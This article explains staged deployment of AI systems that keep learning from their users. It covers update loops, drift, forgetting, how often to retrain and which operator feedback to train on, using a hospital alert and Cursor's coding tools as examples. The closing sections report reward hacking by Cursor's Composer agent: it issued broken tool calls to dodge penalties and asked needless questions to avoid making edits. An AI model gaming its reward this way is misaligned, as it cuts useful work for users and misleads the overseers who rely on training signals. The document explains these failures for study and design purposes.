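# Staged deployment of AI systems that keep learning from their operators

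## What changes when a deployed system keeps learning

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps and testing it at each step before more people rely on it. This is simplest when the system stays the same between steps. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release because of data from its own use. Typically, its developers keep training it on what its operators (the people who work with it or supervise it) accept, correct, override or ignore. Such a system may pass a test in March and behave differently in April, so its testers have to decide how far the March result still applies.

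Suppose a hospital program reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and nursing notes, and computes the risk that the patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. When the risk passes 20%, a warning appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse either dismisses the warning or accepts it and then examines the patient or calls a doctor. The program stores the choice, and once a month the hospital's engineers retrain the alert on that month's records. This alert is invented, but its parts are common. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. One of them gave ward teams this kind of 24-hour risk, and another logged whether staff acknowledged or overrode its warnings.

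### Parameters, training and the locked model

At the core of the alert is a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into a prediction. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function that determine how much each input counts. A simple risk score may have a dozen of them, while a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, has billions. Training is the search for good values. The engineers take past patients whose outcomes they know, compare the model's predictions with those outcomes, and adjust the parameters to shrink the error. Write xᵢ for the record of patient i, yᵢ for the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorated, 0 if not) and f(x; θ) for the prediction of a model with parameters θ. Training then looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

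(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of patients and L is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the outcome. The engineers leave some patients out of the training data and test the finished model on them, because a model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

A locked model is one whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines the term somewhat more strictly in its digital health glossary. Under its definition, a locked model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and neither its parameters nor its configuration can change with use. Regulators like this predictability. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, the Chinese and Japanese authorities both tend to approve a locked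 version of a medical algorithm. A hospital can still withdraw a locked model after an audit and install a newer one. An adaptive system also has a standing process that changes the system in response to its own use.

### The update loop

That process is a loop, which the ward alert completes once a month. It starts with the released version, the model that nurses currently use. For every warning, the program records the patient's data, the computed risk and the nurse's response. At the end of the month, the engineers convert these records into a feedback signal, which the model will learn from. They might count an accepted warning as 1 and a dismissed one as 0, or wait to see which patients went to intensive care. The two methods can produce different signals for the same patient, since a busy nurse may dismiss a correct warning. The engineers then train a candidate version on the signal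 and compare it with the released version on a reference set, a fixed collection of cases that they keep out of all training. If they accept the candidate, it becomes the new released version and the loop starts again.

Deployed systems learn at very different speeds. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* separates systems that update their parameters in near real time from those retrained in periodic batches, because the frequency and scope of change affect both the risk and the feasibility of oversight. Cursor Tab, which suggests a software developer's next edit, is at the fast end. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should never stop learning, say it handles over 400 million requests a day and takes one and a half to two hours to release an update, collect data and release the next. In medicine, people take part in the learning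 process. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a platform on which radiologists label new scans and correct the outlines drawn on them. The corrected cases are then used for near-real-time retraining, under human oversight that the guide treats as essential.

The interval between updates matters because all testing of a candidate version and the wait for outcomes have to fit inside it. A developer accepts or ignores a code suggestion within seconds. In the organisation that Kopanitsa studied, the outcome of a deterioration warning reached the records after one to three days, and a confirmed diagnosis in the specialty clinics took two to eight weeks. A monthly loop would suit the warnings but would often end before the diagnoses were confirmed.

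### Adaptation without new parameters

A system can change with use even if no one retrains it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several LLMs, divides an agent (an LLM that acts through software tools) into its prompt, its accumulated memory and its parameters. The prompt contains the instructions that the model receives with each task. Developers can let the prompt or the memory grow without changing the parameters. A simpler example is the ward alert's threshold. If the engineers raise it from 20% to 30% because nurses dismiss most of the warnings in between, fewer patients trigger a warning, although the parameters stay the same.

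These changes can be large. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an LLM with fixed parameters an external memory and had it serve simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent was told whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule into the memory for later use. With this feedback alone, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times its rate without the memory. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after failed attempts, the rate rose to 2.6 times. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefits. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, the feedback contained no errors, and the agent went through the same 97 tasks four times, so the result concerns recurring requests with perfect feedback. It still shows that a system can learn substantially while its parameters stay fixed.

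Agents with fixed parameters can also lose much of what they have gained. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on streams of tasks that changed in kind partway through. In one stream, the agent first practised on requests with missing details, where it should ask the user, and then on complete requests, where asking is a fault. A method that rewrites part of the prompt after feedback raised success on the incomplete requests from 53.8% to 69.3%. After fifty complete requests, success on the incomplete ones had dropped back to 56.3%. The model was locked in the sense that its parameters were fixed, but the agent was still an adaptive system. Under the FDA's wording, the agent would not count as locked, because its configuration changed with use.

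### Stationarity and drift

Training on past cases relies on stationarity, the assumption that future cases will follow the same distribution. Let Pₜ(x, y) be the probability, at time t, of meeting a patient with record x and outcome y. Stationarity holds if Pₜ(x, y) is the same at every t. Classical machine learning makes this assumption as standard, but *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020) lists everyday reasons why it fails: the seasons change, customers want different things, and sensors age.

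Drift is a change in the joint distribution Pₜ(x, y) over time. Because Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x), drift can come from a change in Pₜ(x), Pₜ(y | x), or both.

Covariate shift is a change in Pₜ(x), the mix of inputs, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If the hospital opens a geriatric ward, the alert assesses many more eighty-year-olds, though an eighty-year-old with given readings is as likely to deteriorate as before. This causes harm when the newly common inputs were rare in training. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its diagnostic screening and, as a result, laboratory values that a model relies on heavily become scarce.

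Concept drift is a change in Pₜ(y | x), the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose that doctors begin to treat falling blood pressure earlier. The same readings then lead to intensive care less often, so the relation the model learned is out of date even for familiar types of patient. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring* gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when admissions moved sharply towards higher-risk patients and people with milder illness stayed away. That example also looks like covariate shift. The two often occur together, and engineers cannot tell from a fall in accuracy alone which one they have.

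Drift also varies in pace. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data streams, distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from gradual drift, in which cases from the old and new distributions are mixed for a while, and incremental drift, in which the distribution changes slightly at every step. In recurrent drift, an old pattern returns, as happens each winter on a respiratory ward. Terminology varies between sources. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies "concept drift" to any change in Pₜ(x, y), whereas the FDA's "data drift" covers only changes in the inputs.

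Drift is common. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 emergency presentations to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it quarter by quarter on patients from the next six years. They found substantial drift between the training years and the later ones, and also within the six later years. A system can also cause drift by changing what people do, which researchers call a performative effect.

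### What a test result covers

A test measures one version of a model, v, on cases from one distribution, P, so its result can be written as A(v, P). If v or P changes, the result still holds for the old pair, but how far it carries over to the new pair is an empirical question.

For a locked model only P changes, and that can be enough to make the model perform worse. Kopanitsa's deterioration system kept the same parameters, inputs and threshold throughout. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above a randomly chosen patient who did not, was 0.82 in the test before release, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 afterwards. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, worsened more. If a well-calibrated alert assigns a risk of 20% to a hundred patients, about twenty of them deteriorate. The calibration slope, which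 should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, went from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71 over the same periods. With a similar decline, the ward alert's 20% threshold would no longer pick out the same patients as in testing, even if the model still ranked patients tolerably well.

Kopanitsa found that loss of calibration was far more closely associated with missing and late data than with any change in the patients' demographics. This suggests that the hospital's record-keeping is the most likely cause, but a retrospective study of four systems in one organisation cannot establish that.

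In an adaptive system, v changes too. After a year of monthly updates, the ward alert may have had a dozen released versions, and the original test covered only the first. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, calls learning over time "internal drift" and recommends continued monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful control over which configuration is in use. Even a small update may need a broad test. The prompt-rewriting agent of Chen and colleagues lost most of its gain on one kind of request while it was practising another, and a test of only the current kind would have missed the loss.

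### Linear and dynamic deployment

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, think that treating the people on the ward only as a source of data, as the discussion has so far, leaves out too much. They call the prevailing approach in medicine the linear model of deployment: developers train a model, freeze its parameters, release it and monitor it. Developers can in principle update the model after release, but Rosenthal and colleagues know of few examples. Under this approach, the thing being tested is a particular set of parameters.

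In what Rosenthal and colleagues call dynamic deployment, training, use and monitoring happen at the same time, and the test covers the whole system. That system includes the model, the operators with their habits and values, the screen that shows the warning, the workflow around it and the mechanism that produces updates. Two wards could run the same version of the alert on similar patients and get different results, because nurses on one ward call a doctor at every warning and nurses on the other have learned to click it away. Rosenthal and colleagues also list adaptations that don't alter the model, such as redesigning the interface, training the users and adding guardrails that constrain an LLM's output. They treat linear deployment as the special case of dynamic deployment in which there is no feedback.

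Counting operators as part of the system seems right, and the calibration figures above support it, since performance changed while the parameters stayed fixed. Rosenthal and colleagues also hold that it is unnecessary to disentangle what each component contributes, provided that the whole does well on measures such as patient outcomes. This is harder to accept. If more patients deteriorate unnoticed in the month after an update, and the wards changed their shift patterns in the same month, the hospital may prudently return to the earlier version (rollback). Whether that will help depends on which change did the damage, and the hospital cannot tell from the outcome measure alone. The Rosenthal article is a proposal and reports no trial of its own. It cites as precedent a kind of early-stage clinical trial in which a statistical model assigns patients to the arms of the trial, and the investigators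 keep updating that model as results come in. This is a real precedent for learning during use, but such a model is much easier to inspect than an LLM.

Rosenthal and colleagues describe a medical model as usually moving from problem and design, through development and silent deployment, to production and monitoring. An adaptive system needs some additions to these stages, mainly decisions about the learning itself.

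| Stage | What happens | In the ward alert |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to learn | The hospital chooses between a locked model and an adaptive system, and sets the pace of updates | Monthly retraining |
| Choice of feedback | Engineers decide which actions or outcomes to train on | Nurses' responses, later transfers to intensive care, or both |
| Change plan | A document fixed before release states what updates may alter, how to test them and what the risks are | Parameters may change, the 24-hour prediction may not |
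| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from those who decide | The program logs risks and nurses see no warnings |
| Wider use | More operators receive the output, step by step | One ward, then several |
| Acceptance of updates | Engineers compare each candidate version with the released one | A decision every month |
| Monitoring and rollback | Staff watch the released version and restore an earlier one if necessary | Checks on missed patients and dismissed warnings |

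Each monthly update of the alert goes through the same comparison of versions and the same monitoring afterward. A change outside the plan, such as predicting deterioration over 48 hours instead of 24, needs a new plan and another silent trial.

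## Deciding whether the system should learn in use, and how often

The first decision is whether the ward alert should learn at all, since the hospital can avoid most of the staff time spent on monthly retesting by not letting it learn. There are roughly three options. The hospital can install a locked model. It can retrain the model in batches, perhaps monthly or yearly, and have engineers test each candidate version. Or it can update the alert every few hours, or even after every response, but then automatic checks have to replace most of the engineers' testing. The last two options overlap, since Cursor Tab's updates, up to two hours apart, are still batches.

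### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues make the most direct argument for continuous updating, which concerns reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, an agent (here any system that acts, not only an LLM) receives a reward, a number that scores the result of its action. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, to get more reward. If the ward alert worked this way, its actions would be to warn or stay silent, and the nurse's response could serve as its reward. Developers usually train a policy, freeze it, and train again once performance has fallen too far. Behdin and colleagues think this is a mistake in what they call measurable deployment, where the agent lacks the capacity, time or data to find the best possible policy but still receives a reward signal after release.

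They accept that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that provably solves the game and so can't raise its win rate by learning more. They argue that most deployments are different because what the agent faces keeps changing, for four reasons. The agent's own actions change what it meets next, as when Lyft's ride-matching system sends a driver across town and so alters which matches are possible later. Conditions outside its control also drift. Goals can change too, as when a hospital decides to tolerate more false alarms in order to miss fewer patients. And some situations are new, including rare disasters that the agent has wrongly come to treat as impossible. Drift covers much of this list, but a change of goals can make a policy worse even if Pₜ(x, y) stays the same, because the hospital now scores the same results differently.

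The conclusion rests on a definition that Behdin and colleagues take from Abel and colleagues (2023), under which a problem calls for continual RL if the best agents never stop learning. They picture learning as a search through the set of policies the agent can represent. If the agent can reach an optimal policy in that set, the best agent stops searching once it finds one. Otherwise, any policy it settles on will do badly in some future situations. The agent can tell which ones from the reward, so it can do better by continuing to search than by settling.

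In one experiment, an agent had to swing a simulated pendulum upright and keep it there while friction grew in its rusting joint. The agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers copied its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. The frozen policy came to match the learner on an ordinary pendulum but fell behind on the rusting one, because it had not learned the stronger pushes that a stiff joint needs. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Freezing clearly reduces performance when the world changes faster than updates arrive. But the pendulum's reward is exact and comes at every step, while a nurse's response is inexact and not always prompt.

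The argument is also about the best agent, but a hospital has only one particular training procedure. If the feedback is misleading, that procedure can make a mediocre policy worse, and the hospital would have done better to stop training.

### Whether an available signal is good enough

Behdin and colleagues partly concede this. Their definition of measurable deployment requires only that a signal be available, but when they answer objections they limit their position to cases where the signal "exists and can be trusted". Their position depends heavily on that second condition, yet they count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback, which seems too generous. A developer who accepts a code suggestion thought it looked right at the time, but a bug may turn up a month later.

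An RL system will also exploit whatever its reward fails to capture. According to daily.dev's summary of a post by Cursor, the company's coding agent, Composer, learned to issue broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking needless questions, even though a reward signal was available throughout.

A noisy reward can make a model worse even when nothing exploits it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating the same LLM, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model trained on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, in order, and had to predict from each report whether the company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Reports are only weakly linked to share prices, and an RL method called GRPO made the model less accurate on both past and future years. GRPO did better in another test, where the model had to learn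 facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia and the answers were much more definite. It produced the largest single gain there of any method that changes parameters.

General-purpose LLMs may have no numerical reward to learn from. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that real use mostly returns text, such as an error message or a description of what happened, and that building a reward function for every new deployment is impractical. But a model can learn from text directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained models on logged conversations, using each user's next message as a hint about how the previous answer should have gone. It reports better instruction-following on standard benchmarks and no loss elsewhere, which is encouraging, although benchmarks are not the same as a live service. *Different Feedback, Different Updates*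 (2026) uses a more cautious method that updates the model selectively, because a single reply may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no sound basis for any lasting change.

Behdin and colleagues suggest that practitioners ask whether their system still receives evaluative feedback, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. They conclude that if all three answers are yes, a fixed policy performs worse than it could. A hospital should also ask whether the feedback agrees with the outcome that matters. It can check this on old records before letting the alert learn, by comparing which warnings nurses accepted with which patients later deteriorated.

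The commercial results don't settle the matter either. Cursor reports that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Behdin and colleagues cite this as a benefit of training continuously. But the figures are the company's own, and they compare a new model with an old one, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from frequent updates and how much from training on acceptance at all.

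### Reasons to lock the model

Locking a model makes most sense when the task is predictable and the model already does it well, because each update then adds risk for little gain. Behdin and colleagues warn that tasks can look more stable than they are, since even a robot arm that repeats one movement loses accuracy as its joints wear. This is a good reason to monitor a locked model, but it may not be a reason to let the model learn.

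High-risk uses also favour locking, especially when the system acts without a person reviewing each decision first. A nurse can dismiss a bad warning, but a program that set drug doses by itself would apply a bad update to every patient until someone noticed. It would also lose one of the main sources of feedback, because no operator would accept or correct each decision.

Continuous learning could also make a model less consistent, so that it behaves differently for different users. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust static models because what worked yesterday should work today. Malicious users could also manipulate a model that keeps learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that they could easily train a chatbot to be racist if it updated after every piece of user feedback.

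Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are not safe either, because they degrade or depend on people to intervene. This is true, but it shows only that locked models carry risks. The results they cite concern reward, acceptance rates and revenue, and don't compare the harm done by locked and learning systems.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that trains on new data can lose earlier skills, often abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters serve old and new tasks, and ordinary training on new data has no term that protects the old ones. Let L_old and L_new be the average losses on the old and new cases. One training step moves the parameters a small distance η against the gradient of the new loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest:

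θ′ = θ − η∇L_new(θ)

To a first approximation, the old loss then changes by

L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss goes up. A step that improves the ward alert for geriatric patients can then make it worse for surgical patients.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measured forgetting by training on three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt without changing the model's parameters, raised financial accuracy by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Only one method, which pulls each new version of the model towards the previous version's answers, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. In the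 Wikipedia test, though, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results come from one fairly small model, and the paper warns against reading them as a ranking of methods, but they suggest that protection against forgetting in one setting may fail in another.

IBM groups the remedies for forgetting into three types. Replay mixes old cases, or imitations of them, into the new training data. Regularisation discourages changes to important parameters. The best-known example, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty proportional to Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss, where θᵢ* is a parameter's old value and Fᵢ measures how much earlier tasks depended on it. Dynamic architectures add new capacity for new skills. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) resembles this approach because it freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra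 parameters. According to Transformer, LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

Forgetting also requires more testing, because it is hard to rule out. Suppose each of twelve monthly updates adds a new kind of case that later versions must still handle. The engineers then run one test in the first month, two in the second and twelve in the last. That makes 78 tests in the year, instead of the 12 they would run if they tested only each month's new kind of case.

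### Learning only between periods of operation

A system can learn from use without changing while people rely on it. *Train the Trainers* (Yarlagadda, Bandara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed this way for mental-health support on the battlefield. A soldier who has recovered from psychological distress and trained as a peer supporter consults several LLM agents about a comrade's symptoms and what to do next. The system collects the agents' outputs and the soldier's feedback. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on more specific data) happens only between operational cycles, and the system's behaviour stays the same during active use.

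If the models stay fixed during a cycle, investigators can trace harmful advice to the version that produced it and test that version again. But a fault that appears on the second day lasts until the end of the cycle unless someone withdraws the system. Yarlagadda and colleagues have built a prototype, but the evidence for its learning process is thin. The fine-tuning they evaluated used 500 conversations between psychiatrists and patients, many of them synthetic, and no feedback from deployed soldiers.

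A hospital ward has no gap between missions, but it can get much the same benefit by keeping each version fixed for a set period and announcing when the next one will replace it. The monthly loop already works this way.

### Choosing the interval

Frequent updates keep the training data fresh, which matters more for some methods than for others. Cursor Tab's method tries to raise the expected reward

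J(θ) = E[R(s, a)]

where s is the developer's situation and a is a suggestion drawn from the current policy. Once an update changes θ, the old records contain the wrong mix of suggestions, and the engineers can no longer use them to estimate accurately which change would raise J. Records from the current version are "on-policy". Cursor updates Composer about every five hours to keep its data on-policy, and even then finds the signal so noisy that it needs large batches. The ward alert is less demanding if it learns from patients' outcomes. Last month's records are still useful as long as the relation between readings and outcomes has not drifted and the warnings themselves have not changed the outcomes much.

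A longer interval leaves time for testing. To judge one version on live results before the next replaces it, the hospital needs an interval T that satisfies

T ≥ n/r + D + C

Here n is the number of relevant cases the test requires, r is how many arrive per day, D is the delay before outcomes are known, and C is the time needed to analyse them and decide. Suppose that 10% of the patients who deteriorate do so without a warning, and that a bad update raises this to 15%. A conventional test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the harm, needs nearly 700 deteriorating patients under each version. At a hundred such patients a month, that takes about seven months, and monthly updates would have replaced the version six times by then. Testing on a reference set is faster, but it can't show how nurses respond to the new warnings.

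A service with hundreds of millions of requests a day gathers n cases very quickly, but its volume does not shorten D, the delay before an outcome is known. If a code suggestion introduces a security flaw that someone finds three months later, a model like Cursor Tab may have gone through about a thousand newer versions in the meantime.

Waiting also carries a risk, since the deterioration system that Kopanitsa studied lost noticeable calibration within its first six months. A hospital can sensibly start with an interval between updates long enough to catch the slowest serious harm it is watching for, and shorten it only if drift would do more damage in the meantime. In regulated fields, the law may also limit what an update can change. Behdin and colleagues suggest that engineers simulate drift or disturb the reward during development, and see how the system copes, to find out how fast it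 needs to adapt. They also recommend keeping a fallback policy and treating saved models as evolving rather than as separate versions. It is hard to do both well, because a fallback is useful only if the hospital knows exactly which version it is restoring.

### How far general-purpose models learn from use

The leading chatbots are closer to locked models than they may seem to their users. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of LLMs, says that providers update deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, rather than after each conversation. According to Transformer, a chatbot that appears to remember someone is retrieving notes from a separate database, and its parameters stay frozen.

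Some learning from use does occur, but it reaches people through a later model. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company can use consumers' conversations to train future Claude models if the users allow it, and keeps that data for up to five years. These terms exclude business and API use. *Online Experiential Learning* therefore overstates the case when it says that the experience gained in deployment is discarded.

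Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that it isn't. Developers can train a coding model on thousands of identical copies of a task, but they can't replay a court case or the founding of a company thousands of times. He thinks models will have to learn such work from scarce and ambiguous experience, and that the lessons must end up in the parameters because a store of past context can't keep growing forever. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, shares his concern. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) reports a related complaint from Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik that deployed systems depend on teams of engineers to retrain them. They propose a controller that would decide when a system learns by observing and when by acting.

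Patel also sets out the opposing view that a model might learn a job without any change to its parameters if its context window, the text it can take into account at once, held six months of work. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that LLMs would transform society even without continual learning. Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic are often placed on the same side, but they instead claim that the problem is easier than it looks. Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

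Part of the dispute is over what counts as learning. Patel means changes to a model's parameters, whereas *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a recent benchmark for agents, also counts changes to information stored outside them. The experiments so far don't clearly favour either side. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, agents worked through chains of tasks in a simulated Gmail, with each step depending on the one before. A written playbook of lessons raised one model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% with no change to its parameters. Fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from zero to 40%. Both approaches failed on nearly all ten-step chains. The paper concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of the settings it tested, but larger models may behave differently.

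### Conditions that favour each option

Most organisations face a narrower decision than these researchers, because a system like a ward alert only has to keep doing one job well. The alert's outcomes arrive within days, nurses check its warnings, and its performance falls over months, so batch retraining suits it best. The evidence on missed patients suggests retraining it less than once a month. When the conditions below conflict, the severity of a bad output should usually matter most.

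| Condition | Locked model | Retraining in batches | Frequent or continuous updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Little change, or slow enough for occasional replacement | Performance falls over months | Performance falls within hours or days |
| Feedback | Sparse, misleading or easy to exploit | Useful once engineers have checked it | Plentiful, and in close agreement with the outcome that matters |
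| Delay before harm appears | Longer than any practical interval | Days to months | Minutes to hours |
| Bad outputs | Severe, with nobody able to intervene | Serious, but operators can catch them | Minor and easy to undo |
| Testing | Slow or expensive | Affordable for each candidate version | Automatic, and broad enough to detect forgetting |
| Pattern of use | Behaviour must stay the same for everyone over long periods | Natural breaks, or fixed dates for new versions | Constant use in which small changes are acceptable |

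## Choosing what to learn from operators

If the hospital lets the ward alert learn, its engineers have to decide which records count as feedback, because a single warning leaves several. Suppose a nurse clicks to accept a warning two seconds after it appears, examines the patient and writes in the notes that nothing looks wrong. Fifteen hours later, the patient moves to intensive care. The click and the transfer both suggest that the warning was right, but the note suggests that it was wrong. The engineers could train on any of the three, and each choice would produce a different model.

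### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | How pleased someone is who bothers to rate | Seconds to minutes | Few people rate, and they may reward a pleasant tone |
| Accepted suggestion or alert | That the operator let the output through | Seconds | Haste and deference look the same as agreement |
| Retained suggestion | That the output survived later work | Minutes to weeks | Perhaps nobody looked at it again |
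| Edit | The gap between the output and what the operator wanted | Minutes | Matters of taste look like errors |
| Override | That the operator disagreed with a decision | Seconds to minutes | The operator may be wrong, or may know something the record lacks |
| Takeover of control | That the operator thought the system was failing, and what they did instead | At once | The operator's action may be no better |
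| Expert label | A specialist's considered judgement | Days to weeks | Specialists disagree, and they see only the record |
| Later outcome | What actually happened | Hours to months | Treatment or chance may have changed it |

Acceptances are plentiful and easy to collect, but hard to interpret. A nurse may accept a warning because she agrees with it, because she wants it off her screen, or because she assumes the program is more likely to be right than she is. Suppose 60% of warnings deserve action and nurses judge correctly whenever they read one, so they accept 60%. If they start accepting a third of all warnings unread, the acceptance rate rises to about 73% (1/3 + 2/3 × 60%), although the model has not improved. Dismissals are ambiguous too. A nurse may dismiss a correct warning because a doctor is already at the bedside.

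Engineers also need a rule for when an operator doesn't respond to an output. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live feedback, counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer has not accepted it within 10 seconds. This rule penalises long suggestions because they take longer to check.

Checking whether operators keep what they accept filters out some hasty acceptances. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first trained its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep. Code that developers keep can still contain a bug that nobody has found.

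Explicit ratings seem clearer, but very few people give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one, often at the end of an emotional or personal conversation. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, so hearts carry some information about satisfaction. But a model trained to predict hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored proper refusals low because people rarely give refusals a heart.

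Expert labels avoid some of these problems. Han and colleagues object that paid annotators who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. This is less of a concern in a hospital, where protecting patients is more important than satisfying the nurse. Labels based on the patient's outcome are even closer to what the ward alert predicts, but a timely warning may prevent the transfer to intensive care and so look like a false alarm.

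### Cursor Tab and the reward for acceptance

Cursor Tab is a useful early example because its reward is easy to write down. In a simplified version that Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

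0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns to make no suggestion below that point. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which fits this design. If both figures are relative changes over similar use, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Developers apparently got about as much code from Tab as before and had fewer bad suggestions to ignore, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than the 28% rise may suggest.

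The same reward could do harm on a ward. If nurses often dismiss correct warnings about one kind of patient, perhaps because the early signs are easy to miss, p is low for those patients and the system learns not to warn about them. Nurses would then get no warnings in the cases where they most need help, and the system would collect no further responses that might correct the mistake.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

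Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argued that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not. They therefore also train Composer on real use, in a cycle with five stages:

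1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the released version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's parameters and applies the changes.
4. It runs the candidate version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the candidate.

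Cursor can complete the cycle this quickly because users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. As agents work alone for longer, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come less often but be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two versions, Cursor found that edits by the improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and reported by the company itself. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, and don't say how long an edit had to survive to count. Users may also have complained less simply because answers arrived faster. Composer's reward comes partly from its edits, so edit retention is not a fully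 independent check on the training.

### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Composer's broken tool calls came from a rule for cleaning the data. A tool call is the agent's request to read a file or run a command, and the engineers originally discarded every example in which the call was invalid. Composer therefore received no penalty for making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail.

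The formula that Jain gives for training Tab helps to explain why this works, assuming that Composer's training resembles it:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a in situation s. A discarded example adds nothing to this average, just like an example with a reward of zero. Suppose success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the zero for a discarded attempt. Training also lowers the probability of the failed attempts. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, the others become more likely, including the broken call. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

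The needless questions came from a gap in the reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. When an edit looked risky, it could ask the user to clarify the request instead. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking once the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share, but they don't describe the new function.

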